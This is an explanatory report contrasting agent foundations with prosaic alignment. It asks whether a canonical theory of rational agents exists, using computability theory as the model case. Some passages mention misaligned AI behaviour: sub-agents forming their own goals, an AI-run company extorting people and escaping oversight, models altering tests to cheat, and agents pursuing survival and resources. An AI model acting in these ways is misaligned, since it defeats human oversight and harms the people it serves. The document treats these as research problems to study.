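# Whether a mathematical theory of rational agents exists to be discovered, and what agent foundations and prosaic alignment each assume about it

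## Two research programmes in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that try to do what people want them to do. Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical concepts and theorems about agents in general, and many of them expect that nobody can safely align a very powerful AI without such results. Researchers in prosaic alignment work on the AI systems that companies already train, and on later systems of much the same kind. The two groups also differ in their beliefs about whether a general theory of rational agents exists to be discovered, as the theory of computation was, and whether having it would help.

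### Alignment, agents and rationality

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns motive rather than skill, so an AI assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner likes them best is still aligned. Others use the word more broadly, to include finding out what people value and protecting those values from manipulation. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) gives a common academic definition, that aligned systems act consistently with human values even when nobody monitors them, and adds that alignment "remains poorly understood".

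In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, illustrates the difficulty with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom fills it, then keeps adding water and floods the room.

An agent here is a system whose choices an observer can usefully describe as pursuing goals based on beliefs. *Mathematical tools*, by the research group Dovetail, describes an agent as having a model of its environment, a set of values, and a way of using the model to pick actions that should make the environment more valuable. A chess program fits this description easily because it has the rules of the game, a score for each position, and a search for moves that lead to good scores. The description is harder to apply to a language model that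 answers questions.

"Rational" has a technical meaning in this field. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, presents the classical account, which has one part for belief and another for choice. A rational agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule: the new probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e* is P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*e*). It also has a utility function *U*, which gives each possible outcome a number, and it takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

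EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not, and the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full. Stopping now has an expected utility of 0.99. If another bucket would raise the probability to 0.995, a rational broom pours it, since its utility function has no term for the wet floor. An agent can be rational in this sense however foolish its goal is.

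Not everyone accepts the classical account as a standard for machines or people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws on arguments that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and objects that a single utility scale may leave out values that nobody can weigh against one another. Much of agent foundations still starts from the classical account, and a good part of its work is finding where that account fails.

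### Agent foundations

MIRI started the programme and named it in a research agenda of the mid-2010s. Much of the work first appears on the web forum LessWrong, where *Agent Foundations*, written by contributors to the forum, describes the programme's subject as "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents". Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant drew up the best-known list of these confusions in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

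Demski and Garrabrant compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold every game he might be playing in his head. Because he is not part of the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can alter her own mind. Theorists have a good account of Alexei in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent. They have nothing comparable for Emmy, and every real agent, human or machine, is in her position. Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, but warn that all four are aspects of one problem.

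Decision theory can fail on even easy choices, such as the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten. But to compare the two, it must work out what would happen if it took the five. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it won't, the probability of taking the five is zero, and the formula for conditional probability requires dividing by zero.

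An agent that reasons by logical proof can choose the worse option, not just get stuck. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program choosing between $5 and $10. It takes the $10 by default, but takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5; if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If the agent proved S, it would take the $5, making the first half of S true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, then applies: if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. Given enough time to search, the agent proves S and takes the $5. Making the agent somewhat uncertain about its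 own actions often fails to fix the problem. Forcing it to try every action occasionally works better, provided that it meets similar choices often enough to learn from them.

Embedded world-models are difficult to build because the agent is part of the world it has to model, and that world is too large for it to represent in full. A robot, for example, cannot store a complete map of a building that contains both the robot and the memory holding the map. It has to use a coarse map that is wrong in places. This is a problem for Bayesian reasoners, which start with a list of possible worlds and rule out those that the evidence contradicts. Many mathematical guarantees for Bayesian learners do not hold in this case, because they require the true world to be on the list.

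Robust delegation is the problem an agent faces when it builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The successor has to learn those goals from a maker that is less intelligent and not very consistent. A client who hires an expert but cannot check the expert's work faces a mild form of the same problem. Researchers would like the successor to be corrigible, meaning that it lets its maker correct it even where its own goals give it a reason to resist.

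Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside a single agent. An agent whose goal is to save the world may set up a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money, and the sub-agent may then propose plans that make money and wreck the world. Such conflict can also arise by accident, because a search through a large enough space of programs for one that does a job well may find a program with a goal of its own. Machine learning closely resembles such a search, so this part of the list bears most directly on present systems.

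The work no longer centres on MIRI, which Demski left in 2024. Three small groups illustrate its present range. One is AIXI Labs, a London non-profit whose core team is Hutter, Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar. They announced it in July 2026 and plan to study risks and safeguards on variants of AIXI, then apply the best results to agents built from language models. They base this plan on the belief that AI agents trained to act over long periods come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, and concede that the claim needs a more rigorous argument. One reader of the announcement replied that theorists could plausibly define a sequence of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to expect systems trained by the usual methods to approach it.

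Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), works on agents that have to learn with limited resources. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* names three areas of study, which are how learners exploit the way complicated things are built from simpler ones, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents deal with one another. Her recent papers address a more modest task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence. The ideal method, Solomonoff induction, does as well in the long run as any computable predictor, but no computer can run it. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives a method that runs fast. Its mistake bound depends on straight-line programs, which are lists of rules that build long strings by joining shorter ones. If the smallest such program for a sequence of length *n* has size *m*, the predictor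 makes at most about *m* log *n* mistakes, up to a constant factor. For a sequence built by repeatedly doubling one block, *m* is around log *n*, so the bound for a million symbols is a few hundred mistakes if the constant is near one. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) adds three further measures of complexity, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) examines a tradeoff between efficiency and the range of patterns a predictor can handle. These theorems are about programs that people can run, but they cover only sequences without randomness, and the programs only predict, with no goals or actions.

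AIXI Labs and CORAL disagree about where to begin. AIXI Labs would prefer efficient algorithms with proofs, if anyone had them for general enough environments, but thinks that building a safety theory directly on such algorithms would amount to replacing deep learning. At CORAL, Kosoy is trying to find these algorithms.

Dovetail does only mathematics, under Alex Altair, whom it describes as a former MIRI fellow. The projects it suggested for its 2025 fellowship included extending a theorem about information and control from one time step to many. The groups doing this work are small. Dovetail was looking for four to six people to work with its two leaders, and CORAL consisted of Kosoy and one colleague, Alex Appel, when she reported spending about $400,000 in a year. All three groups receive British public money through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency or the AI Security Institute.

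### Prosaic alignment

Christiano named the other programme in November 2016, when he considered what would happen if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI. Its makers would probably train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and a numerical reward strengthens those that score well. He worried that people know how to reward what they can measure but have no comparable way to make a system do what they want. A company run by such an AI might become very good at making profits, not only by selling cheaper goods but also by extorting people and manipulating governments, until neither its shareholders nor the police could restrain it.

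He gave several reasons for working on this case first. Researchers could start at once, because the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on details such as the exact design of the network. Where they did, a researcher facing four equally likely designs could prepare for all of them with at most four times the work. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, and expected that whatever AGI people did build would share many techniques with it. He guessed that if prosaic AGI came within fifteen years, an hour of alignment research would be worth perhaps ten times as much as if AGI came later.

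Some MIRI researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every possible attempt. He added that if prosaic AGI could not be aligned, people needed to know early, because they would have to coordinate to avoid building it.

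The claim about details is the weak point, because by Christiano's own account nobody in 2016 could write the code for any of the alignment proposals, and proposals that vague will not depend on many details. But his 10% estimate now looks cautious. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* describes systems that outdo people in competition mathematics and coding, and agents that complete software work that would take a person hours. It is still unclear whether present methods will lead to AGI.

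Prosaic alignment also had origins in machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, lists five practical problems about accidents. One is avoiding side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it is in the way. These researchers asked for experiments on learning systems that already existed, whereas MIRI asked what an agent is.

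Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text and then shape its behaviour with further training. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers. The developers train a second model on these comparisons to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards higher scores. In training on AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons, usually by following principles the developers have written. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data. Developers only indirectly influence what forms inside the network as a result and how the model will behave in situations unlike its training.

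Much of the remaining work is therefore checking. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to find out what it represents and what drives its answers. Evaluators put a model into test situations, such as a programming task in which it could alter the tests instead of fixing the code, and count how often it cheats. Some researchers also have AI systems propose alignment experiments, run them and write up the results. People must then judge work by systems that may be better at it than they are, so the problem of robust delegation arises again in daily practice.

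### What each programme takes for granted

| | Agent foundations | Prosaic alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers study | Agents in general, as mathematical objects | Trained neural networks and their likely successors |
| What counts as progress | A definition that others adopt, a theorem about a whole class of agents, an obstacle made precise | A training method that improves behaviour, a test that exposes a fault, a technique that still works on a stronger model |
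| What they assume about theory | General truths about agents exist, people can find them in time, and they apply to real AI | Alignment can succeed without a general theory of agents, though narrower theory may help |

Dovetail's *Our research agenda* is unusually open about the assumptions in the left-hand column, which it calls bets. Dovetail bets that the safety of an AI depends largely on general properties of its design, such as how strongly it optimises; that mathematics is a more efficient way to understand these properties than experiments on existing models; and that the conclusions will apply to the systems society builds. Each bet could fail while the others hold. For example, a theorem might be true and deep but not describe any machine that anyone will ever run. In 2018, Richard Ngo named the confidence behind such bets "realism about rationality".

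The two programmes also have different standards for success. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano understands MIRI's standard as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He would settle for leaving the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them. By that lower standard, a method that works for a few years and helps to find its replacement is very valuable.

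Many researchers fit neither column. At a conference in 2016, MIRI itself presented an agenda for systems like those of present-day machine learning. Taylor et al. (2016) set out its eight research areas and required that solutions still work on systems far more capable than those of the time. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI developers to the builders of early steam engines, who needed a science of their machines to prevent disasters. He looks for that science in singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates the data a network learns from to the structures that form inside it. In its learning theory agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps fund AIXI Labs, asks for a systematic catalogue of things that engineers do without knowing why they work, such as their choice of batch size (how many training examples the network processes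 before each adjustment). Some of this theory is as abstract as anything at MIRI, but it starts from already trained networks.

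## Schelling mathematics, mundane mathematics and the example of computability

If general truths about agents exist, researchers might work them out by reasoning alone, or might have to extract them from the study of particular agents. On LessWrong in August 2025, Alex Altair of Dovetail described the familiar contrast between scientists, who look for a theory that matches their observations and test its predictions, and mathematicians, who derive theorems from axioms that need not reflect anything real. Researchers developing a theory of agents would have to do both, since its theorems should hold for actual machines, so this contrast does not help much here. *Finding pi and G in Mathland*, a post on the same forum, makes a more useful distinction between two kinds of mathematical theory.

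### Theories and their neighbours

The post has much in common with Fernand0's *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a sequence of posts on what the field could become. One post in that sequence, dated 12 June 2026 on LessWrong, also takes computability theory as its model of success, and Fernand0 may well have written both posts. *Finding pi and G in Mathland* is best read as a sketch. Its author labels it a "Cunningham's law draft, c. 75% finished", after the saying that the quickest way to get a right answer on the internet is to publish a wrong one, and asks critics to concentrate on what would be right.

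It starts with how mathematics applies to the world. When a mathematical explanation is true, the physical things it explains are a "model" of the theory in the logician's sense, meaning that all the theory's axioms are true of them. To the extent that planets obey Newton's laws, they are a model of Newtonian mechanics. Mathematicians, however, explore theories without regard to any connection with our universe. The author thinks this misleads people into supposing that scientists can only reach theories by observing phenomena and abstracting from them. Some theories are easy to find without starting from a phenomenon.

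To explain which ones, the author imagines a landscape, Mathland, in which every theory sits beside others that differ from it only slightly, usually infinitely many of them. One can then ask how visible a theory is from inside the landscape. The number π serves as a warm-up. Suppose that somebody is exploring infinite sums of the form

1/*c* + *a*/(*b* + *c*) + *a*²/(2*b* + *c*) + *a*³/(3*b* + *c*) + …

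for all possible values of *a*, *b* and *c*. The values −1, 2 and 1 give Leibniz's series, 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …, which adds up to π/4. But the explorer has no obvious reason to stop at those values. Somebody exploring geometry, by contrast, runs into π on meeting the first circle.

The gravitational constant G is the opposite case. It determines how strongly masses attract one another, and each possible value gives a slightly different but equally consistent version of Newtonian mechanics. Nothing in Mathland singles out the version with our value, 6.6743 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², so somebody has to measure it, as Henry Cavendish did in 1798 with lead balls and a twisting wire. The author allows that some constants physicists now measure may turn out to follow from something deeper.

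The author calls the visible points "Schelling math" and all the others "mundane math". The first name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, and nearly everybody chose noon. Game theorists now call such options focal points, or Schelling points. The author borrows only the idea of standing out from the alternatives, and may drop the name because it suggests a connection with game theory that the post does not make. The name is also awkward because Grand Central stands out only to people who know New York, whereas Schelling mathematics is supposed to stand out without any local knowledge.

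On this account, most science is finding which mundane theory describes our universe. Some engineering tries to reach a small piece of Schelling mathematics from the mundane side, as a machinist does when grinding a steel ball towards a perfect sphere. Very rarely, somebody finds a piece of Schelling mathematics with large consequences, people discover how to reach it physically, and new things become possible. The author considers computability theory the clearest "and possibly only" example.

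### Objections from readers

One reader of *Finding pi and G in Mathland* pointed out that G is a poor example because its numerical value depends on the choice of units. With distances in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, masses in Suns and times in years, G is about 39.5, or 4π². Moreover, if gravity is the only force, doubling G changes every orbit exactly as doubling every mass would, so the supposed continuum of Newtonian theories is a single theory in different units.

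The reader suggested using the fine-structure constant instead, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137 in any units. The author accepted the correction, with some regret at losing the picture of a constant inside a theory with few axioms, and wondered whether one could still identify a particular value of G by the configurations it allows. This is impossible with gravity alone, for the reason just given, but possible with other forces, because comparisons between forces have no units. For example, two protons repel each other electrically about 10³⁶ times as strongly as they attract each other by gravity. That ratio is a real feature of our universe, and nobody has derived it.

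People have tried to derive such numbers. Around 1930 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington argued from general principles that the inverse of the fine-structure constant must be exactly 136. When experiments favoured 137, he revised his argument to add one. Physicists now measure 137.036. Somebody may still derive the number one day, but Eddington's attempt shows how a clever person can mistake mundane mathematics for the Schelling kind, and how others can discover the mistake by measurement.

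Another reader made the more basic complaint that the mathematics a mind notices depends on its circumstances. Our notion of distance seems to come from the physical world, so finding π through geometry might strike most other minds as bizarre. This reader thought that differential equations give the simplest definition of π, but doubted that beings in an obviously discrete world would have reason to invent a continuous rate of change. The reader also suggested that intelligence may need so much complexity that any thinker lives at a scale where continuous approximations work. Human history also affected which mathematics people developed, since geometry began with building and trigonometry grew with navigation. Mathematicians find some theories simple or compelling partly because of how human minds work.

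The author replied that all this was "alien" to the point. The post assumes that one can discuss mathematics without mentioning psychology, history or other intelligent beings, and the author wrote that if this is wrong, "my post cannot be salvaged". The author agreed that visibility depends on one's standpoint, but counted only standpoints that involve no facts about our universe, including facts about human beings. The author also held that plane geometry is one geometry among many, but that the others are "distinct enough, and discrete enough" for it to remain a clear object.

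That last reply holds even though spheres come in every radius, which seems to make curved geometries a continuum like the versions of Newtonian mechanics. A change of unit turns any sphere into any other, so the only surfaces that are alike at every point and in every direction are essentially the plane, the sphere and the saddle-shaped hyperbolic plane. Rescaling therefore supports the example of geometry, although it undermines the example of G. Of these surfaces, only the plane has the same ratio of circumference to diameter for all circles. On a sphere, with the diameter measured along the surface, the ratio falls from nearly π for tiny circles to 2 for the equator. Our universe does not single out the plane. According to general relativity, space near the Sun is slightly curved, and a sufficiently careful surveyor would find circles there whose ratio is not quite π.

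The complaint about standpoints is harder to dismiss, because "visible" implies an observer and the author wants to use the word without one. A more reliable test would be whether people who start from unrelated definitions provably arrive at the same object.

### Three definitions of π

π passes that test easily. Its geometric definition is the circumference of a circle in the plane divided by its diameter. Archimedes trapped it between 223/71 and 22/7 by drawing polygons with 96 sides inside and outside a circle.

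The definition by differential equation involves no circles. It uses the function *y*(*x*) that starts at zero with slope 1 and always satisfies *y*″ = −*y*, so that the higher it goes, the more strongly it bends back down. π is defined as the first positive *x* at which *y* returns to zero. This is the same number because *y*² + *y*′² is constant. Its rate of change is 2*yy*′ + 2*y*′*y*″, which is zero when *y*″ = −*y*, so it keeps its starting value of 1. The point with coordinates (*y*′, *y*) therefore moves around a circle of radius 1. Its speed is the square root of *y*″² + *y*′², which is also 1 because *y*″² = *y*². The point starts at (1, 0), and *y* next reaches zero when the point arrives at (−1, 0), halfway round. At speed 1, the value of *x* there equals the length of half the circle, which is π.

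Leibniz's series defines π using whole numbers, as four times the sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …. The identity 1/(1 + *x*²) = 1 − *x*² + *x*⁴ − … links this sum to the circle. The area under the left-hand side from 0 to 1 equals the angle whose tangent is 1, which is an eighth of a full turn, or π/4. Finding the area under the right-hand side term by term gives the sum.

A footnote to the post raises the worry that Leibniz's values might stand out from their neighbours because of how the series converges. To some extent they do. If *b* is 2, *c* is 1 and *a* is a real number, the sum is finite only when *a* is at least −1 and less than 1. Leibniz's series therefore lies on the edge of the region where the sum is finite, and an explorer who kept to that edge and tried small whole numbers for *b* and *c* would find it quickly. This spoils the example and makes π more visible than the post claims.

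The inhabitants of a discrete world could also find π, because defining it doesn't require measuring lengths. If they list every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 100, they will find that 6,087 of the 10,000 pairs have no common factor greater than 1. As the range grows, this proportion approaches 6/π², and the first count already gives 3.140 for π. Mathematicians could have named 2π instead, which would make many formulas neater, but nothing important depends on that choice.

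### Canonical, reachable and consequential

*Finding pi and G in Mathland* combines three conditions in its description of the rare successes: the mathematics must be of the Schelling kind, it must have consequences, and people must find a path to it inside our universe. A theory can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Neither the post nor its comments treat them as separate questions, so the division that follows is this report's own.

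A theory is *canonical* if independent definitions turn out to be equivalent and leave no free choice that changes the important results. Canonicity is evidence that a theory is "visible" in the author's sense, though the two are not quite the same. Canonicity is easier to check, because mathematicians can prove that two definitions agree but not which definitions would occur to a mind unlike their own.

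A theory is *reachable* if physical systems in our universe can satisfy it, either exactly or closely enough for its results to apply. Whether they can is a question for physicists and engineers.

A theory is *consequential* if reaching it changes what people can do.

Nim shows that a theory can be canonical and reachable yet matter very little. Two players take turns removing any number of pebbles from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. Charles Bouton published a complete theory of the game in 1901. In the 1930s Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently proved that every finite game in a very broad class, in which both players have the same moves and the last to move wins, is equivalent to a heap of Nim. The convergence is striking, and anyone with pebbles can meet the theory's conditions, but hardly anything has followed from it outside the study of games.

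Mundane theories often matter a great deal. Electrical engineers could do very little without measured values for the conductivity of copper, which mathematics alone could not have supplied. Showing that a theory is mundane therefore shows only that people cannot find it without observing the world. The theory may still be important, and at least as useful as a canonical one.

### Three definitions of a procedure

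Computability theory meets all three conditions, though some more simply than others. It began in 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, for any formula of elementary logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. Anyone who found such a procedure could have just presented it, but proving that none exists required first defining what a procedure is. Mathematicians had only a rough idea of a procedure as a finite list of instructions that a clerk could follow with a pencil, unlimited paper and no imagination. By 1936 logicians had made this idea precise in several very different ways.

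Alonzo Church, at Princeton, used a notation called the lambda calculus, in which everything is a function and the only operation is applying a function to an argument. The number 2 becomes "apply *f* twice" and the number 3 becomes "apply *f* three times", so adding them means applying *f* three times and then twice more. Subtracting 1 is so much harder that Church had begun to think it impossible when his student Stephen Kleene worked out how to do it. After several successes of this kind, Church came to suspect that his notation could express every function that any procedure can compute.

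In lectures at Princeton in 1934, Kurt Gödel developed a suggestion from the French logician Jacques Herbrand. In this approach, a finite set of equations defines a function. For example, the equations *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1 define addition. They turn 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1, then ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1, and finally 4, using only the substitution of numbers for letters and of equals for equals. A function is "general recursive" if some finite set of equations gives exactly one value for every input in this way.

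Alan Turing, then 23 and working in Cambridge, thought about what the clerk does. A clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, be in only finitely many states of mind, and look at only a small patch of paper at once. Turing replaced the clerk with a machine that has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs few rules. It starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1 before stopping. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

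Church and Kleene proved that the lambda calculus and the equations define the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly these functions. The proofs work by simulation. A machine can simulate the equations by writing out every possible derivation, shortest first, until one ends in a value for the input. Conversely, one can encode a machine's tape, state and head position as a single number. Each step of the machine is then arithmetic on that number, and equations can describe both this arithmetic and the search for the first step at which the machine has stopped.

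Agreement was not inevitable. In the 1920s logicians often worked with the primitive recursive functions, which one can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed in advance. This class includes addition, multiplication, powers and almost everything else in ordinary arithmetic, so logicians could easily have mistaken it for the whole of computation. Then Ackermann published a function that a patient clerk could compute but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive. The class lacks open-ended search, in which the clerk tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until something works, with no guarantee that anything will. Church, Gödel and Turing all included open-ended search in their definitions. Once a system has it, adding more tapes, more symbols or a two-dimensional sheet of paper does not let the system compute any new function.

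The definitions of procedure that Church, Kleene, Gödel and Turing gave in the 1930s are provably equivalent, and their shared background does not explain that equivalence. A sceptic could point out that Church, Kleene and Gödel met in the same town, and that Turing was working on the same problem from the same German textbook tradition. This may well explain why all four looked for a definition in the same decade. The New York logician Emil Post also published a machine very like Turing's in 1936, without having seen Turing's work.

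### An absolute notion

Gödel did not accept Church's proposal at first and, according to a letter by Church, called it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Turing's analysis of the clerk changed Gödel's mind, and in a 1946 lecture at Princeton he described computability as the first interesting notion of its kind to have an absolute definition, one "not depending on the formalism chosen".

He compared computability with provability. What a mathematician can prove depends on the axioms, and any reasonable set leaves some truths of arithmetic that can be proved only with stronger axioms. Stronger axioms may also help someone prove that a program always finishes, but they do not change which functions are computable.

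Gödel thought it a kind of miracle that the notion of computability survives the diagonal argument, which breaks most attempts to list everything of some type. Given a computable list of programs that each give an answer for every input, we can define a new function whose value at *n* is the answer of program *n* on input *n*, plus 1. This function is computable, but it differs from each program *n* on input *n*, so it isn't on the list. Every such list is therefore incomplete, which is why the primitive recursive functions can't include every computable function. The argument doesn't rule out a list of all programs, because these may run forever on some inputs. The new function is then computed by a program on the list, say program *k*. On input *k* it would have to give its own answer plus 1, so it never gives an answer, and there is no contradiction.

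Much the same argument proves the theory's best-known limit. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Then one could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and runs forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. The proof requires only that programs can take other programs as data and use one another as parts, so it holds in every version of the theory, whether based on tapes or equations.

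Hartley Rogers proved in 1958 that the versions agree even more closely than this. Suppose one endless list contains all the programs in Python and another contains all the programs in Java, on machines with unlimited memory. Each language can be translated into the other, so they compute the same functions. By Rogers's isomorphism theorem, a computable procedure can also match the two lists one to one, pairing every program with one in the other language that computes the same function. In this sense the languages are the same object with different labels. The theorem applies to any programming system that has an interpreter for its own programs and a mechanical way of fixing one of a program's inputs. These conditions matter because, in the same year, Richard Friedberg constructed a list in which every computable function appears exactly once, and no such pairing exists between it and an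 ordinary language.

Rogers's pairing matches programs that compute the same function, but the paired programs can differ greatly in speed and length. To check whether a word reads the same backwards, a one-tape Turing machine needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the word's length, while a two-tape machine needs a number proportional only to the length. The length of the shortest program for a task also depends on the programming language, which causes difficulties for theories of ideal agents that favour short programs. The canonical status of computability theory therefore extends only partly to the theory of efficient computation.

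Gödel hoped in 1946 that provability and definability might have absolute versions, as computability does, and he had some ideas about how to find them. But no notion of absolute provability has been accepted nearly as widely as Turing's machines have. The success with computability therefore did not justify logicians in assuming that related vague concepts would also become canonical mathematics.

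### From theorems to machines

None of these theorems is about physical objects. The Church–Turing thesis connects them to the physical world. It holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a clerk could compute by following a procedure. Nobody can prove this in the ordinary way, because "a clerk following a procedure" is not a mathematical term. The case for it rests on the agreement between the definitions, Turing's analysis of the clerk, and the absence of any counterexample in ninety years.

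A bolder version replaces the clerk with any physical device, which makes it a claim about our universe that could be false. Robin Gandy proved in 1980 that it holds for machines assembled from discrete parts, given two assumptions from physics, that the parts cannot be arbitrarily small and that signals cannot travel arbitrarily fast. Some solutions of Einstein's equations describe spacetimes in which an observer could learn, within a finite time, the outcome of a computation that runs forever. Nobody has any reason to think that such a place is within reach, but if it were, people could build devices that compute things no Turing machine can. The theory of Turing machines would be as canonical as before, but it would no longer describe the limits of what people can build.

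Quantum computers, a less exotic case, compute no functions that ordinary computers cannot, since an ordinary computer can simulate them if it has enough time. But Peter Shor showed in 1994 that they can factor large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers. So which notion of *efficient* computation applies to our universe depends partly on physics.

No real computer is quite a Turing machine, because its memory is finite. On 21 June 1948 a team in Manchester ran the first program on an electronic computer that stored its programs in its own memory. The program took 52 minutes to find the largest proper factor of 2¹⁸, and the computer's main memory held 1,024 bits. In principle, one could determine whether any program on such a machine will stop by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, which would mean it loops forever. But 1,024 bits have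 about 10³⁰⁸ possible states, so nobody will ever carry out this check by brute force. The theory of machines with unlimited memory is reachable "closely enough" in the sense that, even for this tiny computer, it is a much better guide to what people can find out than the exact theory of finite machines.

It is not entirely clear how much the theory of computability contributed to the development of computers. Turing's 1936 paper describes a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine by reading a description of it from its tape. One piece of hardware can therefore do every computational job, given the right program. John von Neumann knew the paper when he drafted his influential design for a stored-program computer in 1945, and Turing designed one himself soon afterwards. But Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose calculating engine in the 1830s, a century before the theory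 existed, and Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941 without knowing Turing's work. In 1998 Raúl Rojas showed that Zuse's machine was universal in principle.

So the post's story, in which people first find the mathematics and then a path to it, simplifies what happened. Zuse's machine is good evidence that computability is canonical, since an engineer with practical aims built a machine that fit the logicians' theory. It is weaker evidence that people needed the theory to build the machines, although engineers could not have learned what no machine will ever do just by building them.

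Computability is probably not the only such success. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that only one formula for measuring uncertainty, −Σ *p* log *p*, meets a few mild conditions, apart from the choice of unit. He also proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which people can send messages with as few errors as they like. Engineers did not find practical codes that come close to this limit until the 1990s. Information theory seems to be canonical, reachable and consequential, and here the theory clearly came before the technology. Two cases are still very few, but they make a third a little more plausible.

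### Where realism about rationality belongs

*Finding pi and G in Mathland* ends by claiming that the debate between agent foundations and "realism about rationality / prosaic alignment" depends on whether the theory of agents in our universe is mundane or Schelling mathematics. It marks this claim "coming soon" and does not yet argue for it.

The label "realism about rationality" belongs with agent foundations, not prosaic alignment. Ngo coined it for a mindset that he associated with agent foundations and regarded with scepticism. A realist in his sense expects intelligence to have a clean general theory, as momentum does, and so expects something like Schelling mathematics. The pairing with prosaic alignment may come from reading "realism" as a preference for studying real systems. The corrected claim is that realists in agent foundations expect a canonical theory of agents and prosaic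 researchers do not.

Even this corrected version misdescribes some of the people involved. A prosaic alignment researcher can believe that agency has a canonical theory but doubt that trained neural networks come close to satisfying it, or that anyone will find it in time. Christiano's reasons for starting with prosaic AGI would hold even if there were a beautiful theory of agents to discover.

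## The case that a theory of agents can be discovered

Researchers do not yet accept any theory of agents the way they accept Turing's account of computation. Those who expect such a theory therefore argue from the nature of agency and from what people have learned about intelligence so far by studying brains and machines.

### Altair's argument

People ask researchers in agent foundations what experiments they plan to run, and some conclude from the lack of an answer that the field has lost touch with reality. Altair responded in an August 2025 essay on LessWrong that he could hardly think how an experiment would bear on his work, which consists of reading mathematics, pacing, and trying to state and prove theorems.

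He starts from the premise that agency does not depend on its substrate, the material an agent is made of. A chess program makes the same moves whether it runs on silicon or a clerk works through it on paper. If agency is like that, we don't need to learn more about neurons or transistors to find a theory of agents.

Altair's next premise is that AI researchers already have the laws, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know which phenomena will follow, whereas most scientists observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. One example is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival or more resources. He believes that known facts already determine how many AI systems would behave this way, just as a mathematical theory's axioms and definitions determine whether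 a conjecture is true. If so, researchers lack understanding rather than data. In chemistry, by contrast, he says that everyday experience fits many possible laws of matter, and only experiments can decide between them.

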